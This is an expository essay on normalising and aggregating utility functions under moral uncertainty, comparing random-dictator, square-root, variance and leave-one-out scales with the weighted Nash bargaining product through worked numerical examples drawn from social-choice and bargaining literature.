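This argument has a long history in work on dividing money. When a bankrupt estate can't cover what it owes, a rule determines how much each claimant gets. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) recounts O'Neill's 1982 theorem that if pooling or dividing claims must never change the total award for those claims, then everyone must receive money in proportion to their claim. The theorem also assumes that the rule is symmetric and continuous, pays out the whole estate, and ignores claimants who are owed nothing.

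Other rules can fail by rewarding either splitting or merging. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) gives an example. Two people claim 2 each from an estate of 2, so any rule that treats equal claims equally gives them 1 each. One of them then splits her claim into two claims of 1. A rule that pays the same amount on every claim, up to its full value, now pays 2/3 on each of the three claims, so she collects 4/3. A rule that imposes the same loss on every claim pays 1/3 on each of the small claims, so she collects only 2/3. Under the second rule, two people with claims of 1 would gain by merging them.

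Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) consider square roots in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, which studies how to share the reward for adding a block of transactions to a blockchain such as Bitcoin's among "miners", who compete for it with computing power. If shares are proportional to the square roots of the miners' contributions, two miners who contribute 4 units each get half the reward each. But if one of them splits those units equally among four accounts, the accounts' roots add up to 4 against the other miner's 2, so their owner gets two thirds. Shares proportional to squares encourage merging instead. Two miners with 1 unit each, facing a third with 2 units, get a third of the reward between them but would get half if they merged.

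Chen and colleagues prove that if a rule pays out the whole reward and ignores miners' names, it discourages both splitting and merging only when shares are proportional to computing power. Their theorem allows a miner's share to depend on everyone's computing power, so it wouldn't help to let a function's new weight depend on the entire list of weights instead of on its own weight alone.

The random-dictator scale squares weights and still satisfies splitting invariance, because it squares the combined weight of functions that agree, however we list them. This doesn't contradict the point above, since the scale has to use the functions' preferences as well as their weights.

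In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) consider transfers instead of splitting, and require that no group can gain by moving claims between its members. Every award is then the sum of two parts. One part may depend on who the claimant is but not on the size of their claim, and the other, under a mild condition, is proportional to the claim. Equal division of the estate, for example, uses only the first part. Transfers between existing claimants don't change anyone's award, but a claimant who splits in two gets two shares.

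### Merging by degrees

The proof doesn't apply to merging identical functions, because merging takes preferences into account. The method is discontinuous because it treats two functions as either the same or completely separate, so a natural improvement is to merge functions to the extent that they resemble each other.

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) study how to weight items when some are near-copies of others. Their main application is combining many tests of machine-learning models into a single score, where several similar tests could count for too much. They point out that the usual conditions on exact copies guarantee nothing once a copy differs even slightly from the original.

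One condition Berriaud and Wattenhofer consider is class continuity, which requires a group of near-copies to have about the same total weight as one of them would have alone. They show that this conflicts with giving near-copies nearly equal weights, and they weaken class continuity in response. Suppose one item lies far from a tight cluster of three. By class continuity and symmetry, the cluster gets about half the weight. If its three members are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. But if two are much closer to each other than to the third, those two act as near-copies within the cluster and get 1/8 each, while the third gets 1/4. The cluster can be arbitrarily small, so almost identical items can have weights that differ by a factor of two.

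For utility functions, I think we should keep class continuity and accept the unequal weights. If two scaled functions are almost identical, weights of 1/4 and 1/8 give almost the same sum as weights of 3/16 each, because only their total weight matters much.

Here is one method of this kind. Put every function on a scale from 0 to 1, and let k_ij be 1 minus the largest gap between functions i and j on any option. It is 1 if the functions are identical and 0 if they are fully opposed. Then replace √p_i with

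p_i / √(Σ_j k_ij p_j),

where the sum includes i itself. A function that resembles no other gets p_i/√p_i = √p_i, as before. Nine exact copies with weights of 0.1 get 0.1/√0.9 each, or √0.9 between them, so they outweigh the tenth function by 9 to 1. With d at 0.01, the ratio is 8.8 to 1 instead of 75 to 1, and it approaches 9 to 1 smoothly as d shrinks.

But measuring resemblance in this way brings back a form of Arrow's problem. Suppose we add an option F to the running example, and both functions assign it −9. On the scale from 0 to 1, U1 is now 1 at A, 0.9 at B and C, and 0 at F. U2 is the same except that A and B change places. The largest gap is only 0.1, so the functions look 90% alike, though they still rank different options first. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, U1 now outweighs U2 by about 74 to 1, so adding an option that both functions rank last has almost completely undone the repair.

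We could measure the gaps only over options that at least one function ranks highest. That would exclude F, but F would return as soon as any function ranked it highest, even one with almost no weight. If a scale from 0 to 1 is acceptable for comparing functions, range normalisation already provides one and has no double counting to repair.

### Tiny weights

The square root meets the requirement that a function's influence should vanish along with its weight, since √p approaches zero as p does. But it makes small weights much larger. A credence of one in a million has a square root of one in a thousand, and halving a credence reduces its square root by only 29%.

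The third theory introduced earlier has a weight of 0.001 and favours D, the option worth −3 to U2. Under the unrepaired method, A leads B by 0.6%. With square roots, the lottery picks D about 2.2% of the time. U2's scale rises to 0.577, U1's is 0.511, and A's lead over B grows to 13%.

The effect is worse if there are many such theories. Suppose a chooser has 99% credence in one theory and divides the remaining 1% equally between a hundred strange ones. The main theory's square root is 0.995, and each strange theory's is 0.01. If the strange theories all favour an option that is worth nothing to the main theory, they outweigh it by 1 to 0.995. Merging exact copies would help if the hundred theories agreed about everything, but it changes nothing if they favour the same option and disagree about the rest.

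### Changing the scale instead

The other repairs keep the original weights in both places and change how a function's losses determine its scale. As before, x_j is the option that maximises function j, and L_ij is the loss to function i if x_j is chosen. The table shows the resulting ratios of influence in the three test cases, for which we want 9, 9 and 2.

| Method | Scale s_i | 0.9 against 0.1 | 0.9 listed as nine copies | 1/2 against each 1/4 |
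|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | Σ p_j L_ij | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | Σ p_j L_ij over j ≠ i, divided by 1 − p_i | 9 | 81 | 2 |
| Root mean square | √(Σ p_j L_ij²) | 27 | 27 | 2.45 |
| Worst dictator | Largest L_ij | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Dictator variance | Standard deviation of U_i(x_j) when the lottery draws j | 9 | 9 | 1.73 |

Cloning an option doesn't change any of the five scales, because it doesn't change what anyone loses under any dictator. All five, including those that square losses, also pass the test of irrelevant worlds, which ordinary variance normalisation over policies fails. They pass because the lottery draws one dictator for the whole policy rather than a separate one for each world, so L_ij stays the same when an irrelevant coin splits a world in two.

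### Leaving a function out of its own baseline

The leave-one-out scale is a function's average loss when another function is the dictator. Dividing by 1 − p_i removes the factor that turned weights into odds, so the influences match the weights in both cases without copies.

But the method still counts a function's copies as separate dictators. If we list U1 as two copies with 0.45 each, each copy loses nothing when the other is dictator, so its average loss falls from 1 to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. The ratio then rises from 9:1 to 49.5:1. As we add copies, it approaches 90:1, which is worse than the fault the method was meant to repair.

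We could leave out exact copies too, but near-copies would then cause the same jump as merging. As d shrinks, the nine similar functions approach a combined lead of 81 to 1, then drop to 9 to 1 when they become identical.

In the running example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, fixing double counting does not let us use each result as the next baseline, though a commenter on Armstrong's post expected it would. The leave-one-out method still chooses A, and U1's scale is still zero once A is the baseline.

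### Counting large losses more heavily

Squaring the losses before averaging them reduces the double counting without removing it. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, U1's scale is √0.1 and U2's is √0.9. They differ by a factor of 3 instead of 9, so the ratio of influences is 27 to 1. Splitting a function into copies has no effect, because the copies have the same favourite and their probabilities add up.

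We can use any power r in the same way, by setting s_i to the r-th root of Σ p_j L_ij^r. If two opposed functions have weights in the ratio R to 1, their influences are in the ratio R^(1 + 1/r) to 1. The exponent falls towards 1 as r grows, but reaches it only in the limit, where s_i depends only on the largest loss.

The drawback is that unlikely dictators matter more. The last column below shows how far A leads B when a third theory with a weight of 0.001 favours D. A ratio of 1 means a tie.

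| Power r | Influence at weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | A's score divided by B's with the third theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random dictator) | 81 to 1 | 1.006 |
| 2 (root mean square) | 27 to 1 | 1.015 |
| 4 | 15.6 to 1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 11.2 to 1 | 2.15 |
| No limit (worst dictator) | 9 to 1 | 4 |

Someone who wants to reduce double counting to a tolerable level could pick a power such as 4. I know of no argument for any particular power, and the right compromise would depend on how badly the strangest theory's favourite option scores under the other theories.

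The worst-dictator scale is a function's range over everyone's favourites. With only two functions, it equals the range over the Pareto frontier that Gonczarowski and Segev propose, because the frontier runs from one function's favourite to the other's. With three functions, the two ranges can differ. Suppose two functions have different favourites but the same second choice, which is worth 0.9 to both and would be a disaster for the third. This compromise is on the frontier, so it widens the third function's frontier range, but it doesn't affect the worst-dictator scale because it is no function's favourite. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested also taking account of the options that subsets of the functions would choose together, which could include such compromises.

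Both scales have the same weakness, because any theory that favours D quadruples U2's scale, however small its weight.

### The spread over dictators' favourites

The last repair is based on the 2018 comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. It sets a utility function's scale to its standard deviation over the dictators' favourite options, weighting each option by its probability in the lottery.

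For the fully opposed functions of the running example, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) under both. A function with weight p therefore has an influence of p/√(p(1 − p)) = √(p/(1 − p)), the square root of its odds. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the influences are 3 and 1/3, a ratio of 9 to 1.

Dictator variance gives U and −U influence in proportion to their weights even when other functions are present, because the standard deviation satisfies reflection under any lottery. Suppose U has a weight of 0.6, −U has a weight of 0.2, and a third function with a weight of 0.2 favours an option halfway between their extremes. The influences of U and −U should be in the ratio 3 to 1. Dictator variance gives exactly that ratio, while the leave-one-out scale gives 3.5 to 1 and the version with two square roots gives 2.58 to 1.

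The method does less well when functions disagree without being exact opposites. If every function has a different favourite and cares about nothing else, each function's influence is again the square root of its odds. For small weights this is close to the square root of the weight, so the shortfall is the same as before. The function with a weight of 0.04 has 2.03 times the influence of one with 0.01. At weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the first function has 1.73 times the influence of each of the others, and the shared second choice M again beats the first function's favourite.

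In a group of four where two people agree and the others each want something different, each of the two who agree would count for 13% less than either of the others. The argument in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that normalising by variance gives everyone an equal say might support this. But it seems hard to explain to the two who agree why agreeing should make them count for less.

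Small weights can also have a disproportionate effect. The theory whose utility depends only on D has a standard deviation of about 0.032 at a weight of 0.001, so its influence is about 0.032. Under the random-dictator scale, it would be 0.001. Its effect on the other functions is smaller, with A leading B by 2.4%.

Another comment on the same post points out that listing every possible policy is often impractical. It proposes that a good method should be easy to carry out by sampling, and suggests that some form of variance would do best. We can estimate dictator variance by drawing a few hundred theories and recording how much value each function assigns to their favourites. Sampling is less reliable for the worst-dictator scale, because the sample might miss the one theory that sets it.

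### How the repairs compare

In the table, "without a third" means that opposed functions count in proportion to their weights only if no other function is present. "Steeply" means that a function's influence goes to zero as its weight does, but possibly only as fast as the square root of the weight. The entries assume that every function has a single favourite and a scale above zero, because ties and zero scales cause problems for all these methods.

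Range normalisation would pass every test here. The repairs are still worth considering because all of them except merging by degrees are unaffected by very bad options that are nobody's favourite.

| Repair | Cloned options | Splitting | Proportional influence | Continuous as a weight goes to zero | Continuous as two functions converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random dictator) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
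| Two square roots | Yes | No | Without a third | Steeply | Yes |
| Two square roots, exact copies merged | Yes | Yes | Without a third | Steeply | No |
| Two square roots, merged by degrees | Yes | Yes | Without a third | Steeply | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | Yes | No | Without a third | Yes | Yes |
| Root mean square | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worst dictator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dictator variance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Steeply | Yes |

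## Logarithms and the Nash product

A reader of *best utility normalisation method to date* asked whether replacing U_i with ln(U_i) would help. The repairs so far keep the sum and adjust its weights or scales, whereas this suggestion changes what we add up. It leads to a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for settling bargains. (As before, worked numbers that come with no source are the text's own.)

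### A logarithm needs a zero

In the first example, Ann values A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so with equal weights the option with the highest product wins. B's product is 0.36 and the others are 0, so B wins. Multiplying Bob's numbers by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so B still wins. But adding 1 to each of Bob's numbers makes A's product 1 × 1 = 1 and B's 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, so A wins. Weighted sums, by contrast, depend on the units but not on the zeros.

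The expression ln(U_i) therefore means nothing until we fix a zero. We can do this by choosing a baseline, an outcome or lottery that has utility d_i under function i, and measuring gains from there. The rule is then to maximise

Σ p_i ln(U_i − d_i),

which is the same as maximising the product of the gains (U_i − d_i), each raised to the power p_i. This is the weighted Nash bargaining solution. In bargaining theory, the baseline is what happens if the parties fail to agree. The rule considers only options that take nobody below the baseline, because a negative gain has no logarithm.

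We also have to decide whether to take the logarithm before or after averaging over chance. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* explores taking it before, which ranks gambles by the geometric average of their outcomes. In one example, a coin toss turns $100 into $150 or $60. The expected value is $105, but someone who repeatedly staked all her money on such tosses would lose about 5% per toss in the long run.

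That may be a good reason for caution with money, but a utility function already includes its owner's attitude to risk. Suppose everyone values a certain option at 0.5, and a coin toss yields something that everyone values at either 1 or 0.1. Everyone prefers the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.55, but averaging the logarithms would rank the certain option higher. To respect unanimity, we have to calculate each function's expected utility before taking the logarithm.

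### What happens to units and copies

Replacing U_i with aU_i + b turns the baseline into ad_i + b, so the gain becomes a(U_i − d_i). This adds ln a to its logarithm for every option, which doesn't affect the choice, so we don't need a scale s_i.

Splitting a utility function into two copies that share its weight, with q_1 + q_2 = p_i, doesn't change the weighted sum of logarithms as long as it doesn't change the baseline. Both copies then have the same gain, so their terms add up to (q_1 + q_2) ln(U_i − d_i), which is the original term. The random-dictator lottery meets the condition on the baseline because the copies have the same favourite option. Near-copies have nearly equal gains, so there is no sudden change when two functions become identical, provided that the baseline doesn't change suddenly either.

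Cloned options can't affect the product directly, because it depends only on which combinations of expected utilities are possible, and a clone adds no new combination. But they can move the baseline. In the running example, only A has value under U1 and only B has value under U2. Suppose the baseline is each function's average over the options. With A, B and C, both baselines are 1/3, and the product is highest when A and B each have a 50% chance. When the clerk copies A, the baseline becomes 1/2 for U1 and 1/4 for U2, and the chance of A rises to 62.5%. Baselines that clones don't affect include the random-dictator lottery, with ties broken by further draws, and each function's worst point on the Pareto frontier.

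### One case, several answers

Let U1 have a weight of 0.9 and U2 a weight of 0.1. U1 and U2 are fully opposed over options A and B. U1 assigns a compromise option M a utility of 0.95, and U2 assigns it 0.5.

The random-dictator sum gives the functions influences of 9 and 1/9, so A wins with a score of 9 to M's score of about 8.61. If the influences are instead in the ratio 9 to 1, A scores 0.9 and M scores 0.905, so M wins narrowly.

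For the Nash product, we take the random-dictator lottery as the baseline, which is worth 0.9 to U1 and 0.1 to U2. A is ineligible on its own because it leaves U2 at 0. But a lottery that yields M with probability t, and A otherwise, gives U1 a gain of 0.1 − 0.05t and U2 a gain of 0.5t − 0.1. We therefore maximise

0.9 ln(0.1 − 0.05t) + 0.1 ln(0.5t − 0.1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.045/(0.1 − 0.05t) = 0.05/(0.5t − 0.1), so t = 0.38.

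| Method | Choice | Utility under U1 | Utility under U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-dictator sum | A | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with influences of 9 to 1 | M | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Nash product, random-dictator baseline | M with 38%, A with 62% | 0.981 | 0.19 |
| Nash product, worst point on the frontier as baseline | M | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Without lotteries, the random-dictator baseline would also lead to M, the only option at least as good as the baseline for both.

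The product can be read as a weighted sum after all. Let x* be the chosen option or lottery. A small step from x* towards x changes the logarithm for function i in proportion to (U_i(x) − U_i(x*)) / (U_i(x*) − d_i). At the maximum, the weighted total of these changes can't be positive for any x. So x* also maximises Σ p_i U_i / s_i with

s_i = U_i(x*) − d_i.

Each function's scale is its final gain. Here the scales are 0.081 and 0.09, so the influences are in the ratio 10 to 1. At exactly that ratio, A and M tie in the sum, and the logarithms determine the mixture.

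The 2018 commenter who wanted to set scales from the outcome was looking for this kind of circularity. That proposal failed because a function gained influence as its result improved, whereas under the Nash product it loses influence, which is why the process settles. The Nash solution also fits the framework of *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* once we know the result, although the paper lists it among the methods that don't seem to fit. The scale here is the most person i would pay to get that result instead of the baseline.

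### Nash's axioms and a guarantee

Nash showed that, for two people, only the product with equal weights satisfies four axioms, which *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) states formally. No available outcome may be better for both people than the chosen one. If the problem is symmetrical, both people must get the same utility. Changing the zero or unit of either person's utility function must not affect the outcome. Removing options that weren't chosen must not change the choice, provided the baseline stays the same.

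Bargaining theorists call the last axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. Nash's axiom concerns what happens to a choice when the set of options shrinks, whereas Arrow's condition concerns how society ranks two options when preferences about other options change.

Joel Sobel proposed another axiom in 1981. It requires the solution to be at least as good for each person as a fair coin toss in which the winner gets her best outcome and the loser stays at the baseline. Hervé Moulin showed in 1983 that this axiom and Nash's independence axiom together single out the Nash product. Anbarci and Sun extend the theorem to two people with unequal weights by replacing the fair coin with a weighted one.

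We can follow their proof on the case above. We extend the straight line through A and M to (0.99, 0.1) at one end and (0.9, 1) at the other. These points form a triangle with the baseline, (0.9, 0.1). We first suppose that every point in the triangle is available. A draw that picks the first corner with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1 yields (0.981, 0.19). The guarantee requires the solution to be at least this good for both functions. No other point in the triangle is, because this one lies on its outer edge, so it is the solution for the triangle. The combinations that are really available above the baseline all lie inside the triangle and include this point, so removing the rest doesn't change the choice.

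The guarantee also follows from the scales, for any number of functions. Since x* maximises the scaled sum, no option can make Σ p_j(U_j(x) − d_j)/s_j greater than 1, its value at x*. If x is function i's best option among those that leave no function below its baseline, every term is at least zero, so the term for i is at most 1. Function i's gain at x* is therefore at least p_i times its largest gain from any such option. With two functions and the frontier's worst points as the baseline, each function's value at x* is at least its expected value under random dictatorship.

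### Where unequal weights come from

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the weighted solution in 1972, while studying bargains in which each side has private information. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) outlines their axioms, under which versions of a person with different information are separate "types". One axiom concerns splitting a type.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, found a simpler source for the weights. He showed that the two-person solutions that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are exactly those that arise from replicating the people in a symmetrical problem. Suppose nine people have the utility function U1 and one has U2. With equal exponents, the product is (U1 − d_1)^9 × (U2 − d_2). Its tenth root has exponents of 0.9 and 0.1, so maximising the product leads to the same choice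 as using our weights.

For moral theories, treating the weights as shares seems a better account of them than one based on actual negotiations. In some models of negotiation, two people take turns making offers, and as the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution that gives more weight to the more patient person. A credence of 0.9 has nothing to do with patience, but it can be treated as nine shares out of ten.

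The Nash product also gives a group of people who agree a weight proportional to its size, not to the square of its size. If m people want only A and one wants only B, with no compromise available, the product gives A a probability of m/(m + 1). In the earlier example, Ann and Carol want A, Bob wants B, and M is worth 0.75 to each of them. The random-dictator sum chose A outright. The Nash product chooses M if the baseline is everyone's worst outcome, and gives M a 74% chance if the baseline is the random-dictator lottery.

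### When joining forces hurts

Copies keep their combined weight only if we treat them as separate parties or give the group a weight proportional to its size. Suppose three people divide a dollar, each values money in proportion to the amount, and nobody gets anything unless all agree. The equal-weight Nash product gives each person a third. If two of them bargain as one party with the same weight as the third person, that party gets half, or 25 cents each instead of 33.

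Harsanyi noticed that people can lose by bargaining together in this way. Chae and Heidhues generalise this in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*. They show that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens without everyone's agreement, but can benefit them in other situations. Their explanation is that the members give up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one.

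*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions in which a group of c people has bargaining power proportional to c^α, for some constant α ≥ 0. The paradox above is the case α = 0. At α = 1/2, the two partners get about 29 cents each, which is another form of the square-root repair's sensitivity to splitting. At α = 2, they get 40 cents each, so they gain by merging. They get the same 33 cents each whether they merge or not only when α = 1.

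*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) builds the proportional version into a procedure. A randomly chosen member of each coalition makes a proposal, which the other members must accept. One of the accepted proposals, chosen with probability proportional to its coalition's size, then goes to the other coalitions. An earlier version of the procedure gave every coalition the same chance of having its proposal chosen.

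He tests the change on a three-person economy in which poor information reduces what the first two people can produce by themselves. Each of the two expects 109/96, or about 1.135, if they bargain separately. Joining forces lowers this to 1.125 under the earlier procedure but raises it to 1.167 under the new one.

The repair creates a problem similar to that of false names. Suppose two people must agree in order to share one unit, so each expects a half. A third person who contributes nothing then joins the second person's coalition. By Vidal-Puga's formula, the first person's share falls to 1/3, the second's rises to 7/12, and the newcomer gets 1/12. He argues that such people can have bargaining power because their presence can strengthen the coalition they join. That is plausible if they are real participants with a right to make proposals, but the formula also gives a coalition a reason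 to recruit people with no stake in the outcome.

### Bargaining between moral theories

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat moral theories as the bargaining parties and use a chooser's credences as the exponents in the Nash product. They count the product's invariance to splitting as an advantage over My Favourite Theory.

With two options and two opposed theories, the credence-weighted Nash product recommends the random-dictator lottery, provided that the baseline is each theory's worse option. This can change when a good compromise is available. If the theories value three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0), it recommends the middle option for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7.

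But how well the theories can compromise depends on how many decisions we consider together. In another example, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving a million dollars to reduce extinction risk and giving it to help homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

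| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The first number in each cell is the value on total utilitarianism. If Jenny treats the two decisions as one, the Nash product favours letting two die and reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. If she takes them separately, it favours tossing a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. A weighted sum with fixed scales favours letting two die and reducing extinction risk either way, because the values from the two decisions simply add. If the sum's range is reset at every decision, its result depends on whether the decisions are combined, as the Nash product's does, because the options tie in each separate decision.

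Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious objection, because nobody can consider every decision in her life at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. The coin tosses strengthen the objection, since they are much worse, according to both theories, than a package that was available all along.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a related proposal, a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the chooser's credence in it. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 90% of the votes has a 90% chance of winning. Dividing a theory into versions only divides its delegates among those versions.

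If all the delegates voted for their own theory's favourite, the result would be random dictatorship, so they would have a reason to make deals that improve on that lottery. In our worked case, U1 has 90% of the delegates and U2 has 10%. Any lottery between A and M that gives M at least a 20% chance would be at least as good for both as voting without a deal. The threat of a vote doesn't determine which of these deals they should make. Maximising the Nash product gives M a 38% chance, but another theory of bargaining might give a different figure.

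### The baseline decides a great deal

When people bargain, the baseline can sometimes be a fact, such as what each would earn if a contract fell through. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so no such fact fixes the baseline. They consider as baselines each theory's worst option, its worst point on the Pareto frontier, the random-dictator lottery, and outside standards such as doing nothing. In the worked case, switching from one of these baselines to another raised the chance of M from 38% to 100%.

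Using each function's worst option as its baseline brings back the problem of Arrow's dreadful option. If we add D, worth 0 to U1 and −3 to U2, to the running example, U2's baseline falls to −3. Even A is then worth 3 more to U2 than the baseline, so losing B matters less, and choosing A for certain maximises the product instead of an even chance of A or B. If the baseline is each function's worst point on the frontier, the even chance still maximises the product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that measuring each function's range or variance over the frontier gives a weighted sum the same protection, so they count the two approaches as equally good on this point.

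The random-dictator baseline is also unaffected by D, but it still jumps when a new option becomes somebody's favourite. Suppose we add E, which is worth −3 to U2. If E is worth 0.99 to U1, just less than A, then A and B each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If E is worth 1.01 to U1, U2's baseline falls from 0.5 to −1, and A is certain to be chosen.

A function with a tiny weight can also still veto an option. In an earlier example, a third function with a weight of 0.001 assigned a utility of 1 to A and B and 0.999 to a popular compromise. The random-dictator baseline gives this function a utility of 1, so the compromise falls below its baseline. The Nash product excludes such options before comparing gains, however small the function's weight.

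Sophie's case shows how far the baseline can favour a theory with little credence. She has only 1% credence in absolutism, which forbids lying. If the baseline is the worse of her two options on each theory, she should lie with probability 0.99, as under random dictatorship. Suppose instead that the baseline is the worst outcome each theory can describe, which is ten billion lives of agony for utilitarianism and telling the lie for absolutism. Unless her world is worse than an empty one, both of her options are better than the utilitarian baseline by at least ten billion lives. Saving her family of four barely changes the logarithm of that gain, so she should tell the truth for certain.

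Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition for this kind of takeover. For two opposed options, the theory with less credence wins outright if the ratio of its credence to the other theory's exceeds

[(u_1(a_1) − u_1(a_2)) / (u_1(a_2) − u_1(d))] × [(u_2(a_2) − u_2(d)) / (u_2(a_2) − u_2(a_1))].

Here theory 1 has more credence and favours a_1, and theory 2 favours a_2. The first fraction is small when the baseline is terrible on theory 1, because even a_2 is then a huge improvement on it. They conclude that the Nash product resists fanaticism somewhat better than a weighted sum, but isn't immune to it.

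People in a group may be able to move the baseline themselves. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a dollar, and Bob can destroy ten dollars of Ann's property at no cost to himself if they fail to agree. Ann's baseline is then −10, and the product (x + 10)(1 − x), where x is her share, is highest at x = 0, so Bob gets the whole dollar. A real negotiation might end this way, but that is a poor reason to call the result fair. The random-dictator baseline avoids this problem as long as carrying out the threat isn't anyone's favourite option.

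### Preferring a lottery to every option

Suppose A and B are the only options and the functions have equal weights. With a baseline of (0, 0), A and B each have a Nash product of 0, while an even chance of A or B has 0.25, so the lottery ranks above both options. A weighted sum never ranks a lottery above all of its possible outcomes, because the lottery's score is the average of their scores.

The preference violates the independence axiom, because mixing the same lottery into both sides of a comparison can create a preference where there was none. A and B are equally good, so they should remain tied if each is replaced by B with probability one half. Instead, A becomes an even chance of A or B, which is better than B for certain. By Harsanyi's theorem, some such violation is unavoidable if we give up weighted sums but keep unanimity.

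Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a practical objection through the case of James, who is unsure whether to give his charitable budget to fighting poverty or to helping animals. Many people in his position want to split the money. If each theory's value rises in proportion to the amount spent, splitting the money maximises the Nash product, but so does drawing lots and giving everything to the winner. Few people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the draw. This suggests that the Nash product gives the answer they want for the wrong reason, and it contributes to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's tentative verdict that a weighted sum is better.

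Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the foundations of decision theory, rejects the independence axiom and defends the preference for lotteries as a concern for fairness. He calls his approach geometric rationality, because it takes a weighted geometric average of the parties' expected utilities. In one of his examples, a couple is deciding where to live. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston, but he may get a job offer in California. The following numbers fit this example, assuming equal weights and a baseline of zero.

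| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her utility | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| His utility | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If California is impossible, Boston has the higher Nash product, at 2 × 2 = 4 compared with 3 × 1 = 3 for Atlanta. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance of the California offer, which they would accept, and they must plan for the other 20%. Planning on Atlanta gives her an expected utility of 2.2 and him 8.2, for a product of about 18. Planning on Boston gives her 2 and him 8.4, for a product of 16.8. So they plan on Atlanta, because the chance of California already serves his interests well.

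The standard objection is that such a couple can be exploited. As Harwood notes, defenders of the expected-utility axioms argue that anyone who breaks them will accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Suppose the offer falls through, and somebody charges a penny to change the plan from Atlanta to Boston. If the couple considered only the options still open, they would pay to undo a plan they had freely made. Garrabrant replies that they should refuse and keep to the plan, because the partner who wanted California has already had his 80% chance of it, and Atlanta was part of the bargain that made the plan fair.

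Someone who follows the Nash product needs the same commitment after a coin toss. If A and B are equally good and the coin lands on A, recalculating would lead her to toss again. She therefore has to choose a plan once and carry it out, which prevents the exploitation but makes her choice depend on possibilities that no longer exist. Committing to a plan also raises the question of when the plan began, the same question that Wei Dai's case of the unknown universe raised for scales.

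One could try to keep both fairness and independence by counting the lost chance as part of the outcome. Atlanta after a fair chance of California would then be a different outcome from Atlanta without that chance, and the couple's reversal would not violate any axiom. But neither person's original utility function distinguishes these outcomes, so the couple would have to add a value that neither had reported.

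The appeal to fairness is strongest for an indivisible good. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single hat, drawing lots seems better than giving it to either of them outright, and a sum that ranks all three options equally seems to leave something out. The appeal is weaker when the parties are moral theories, because nobody is wronged if a theory is never acted on. Someone with equal credence in two opposed theories may have no reason to prefer the coin toss to either option.
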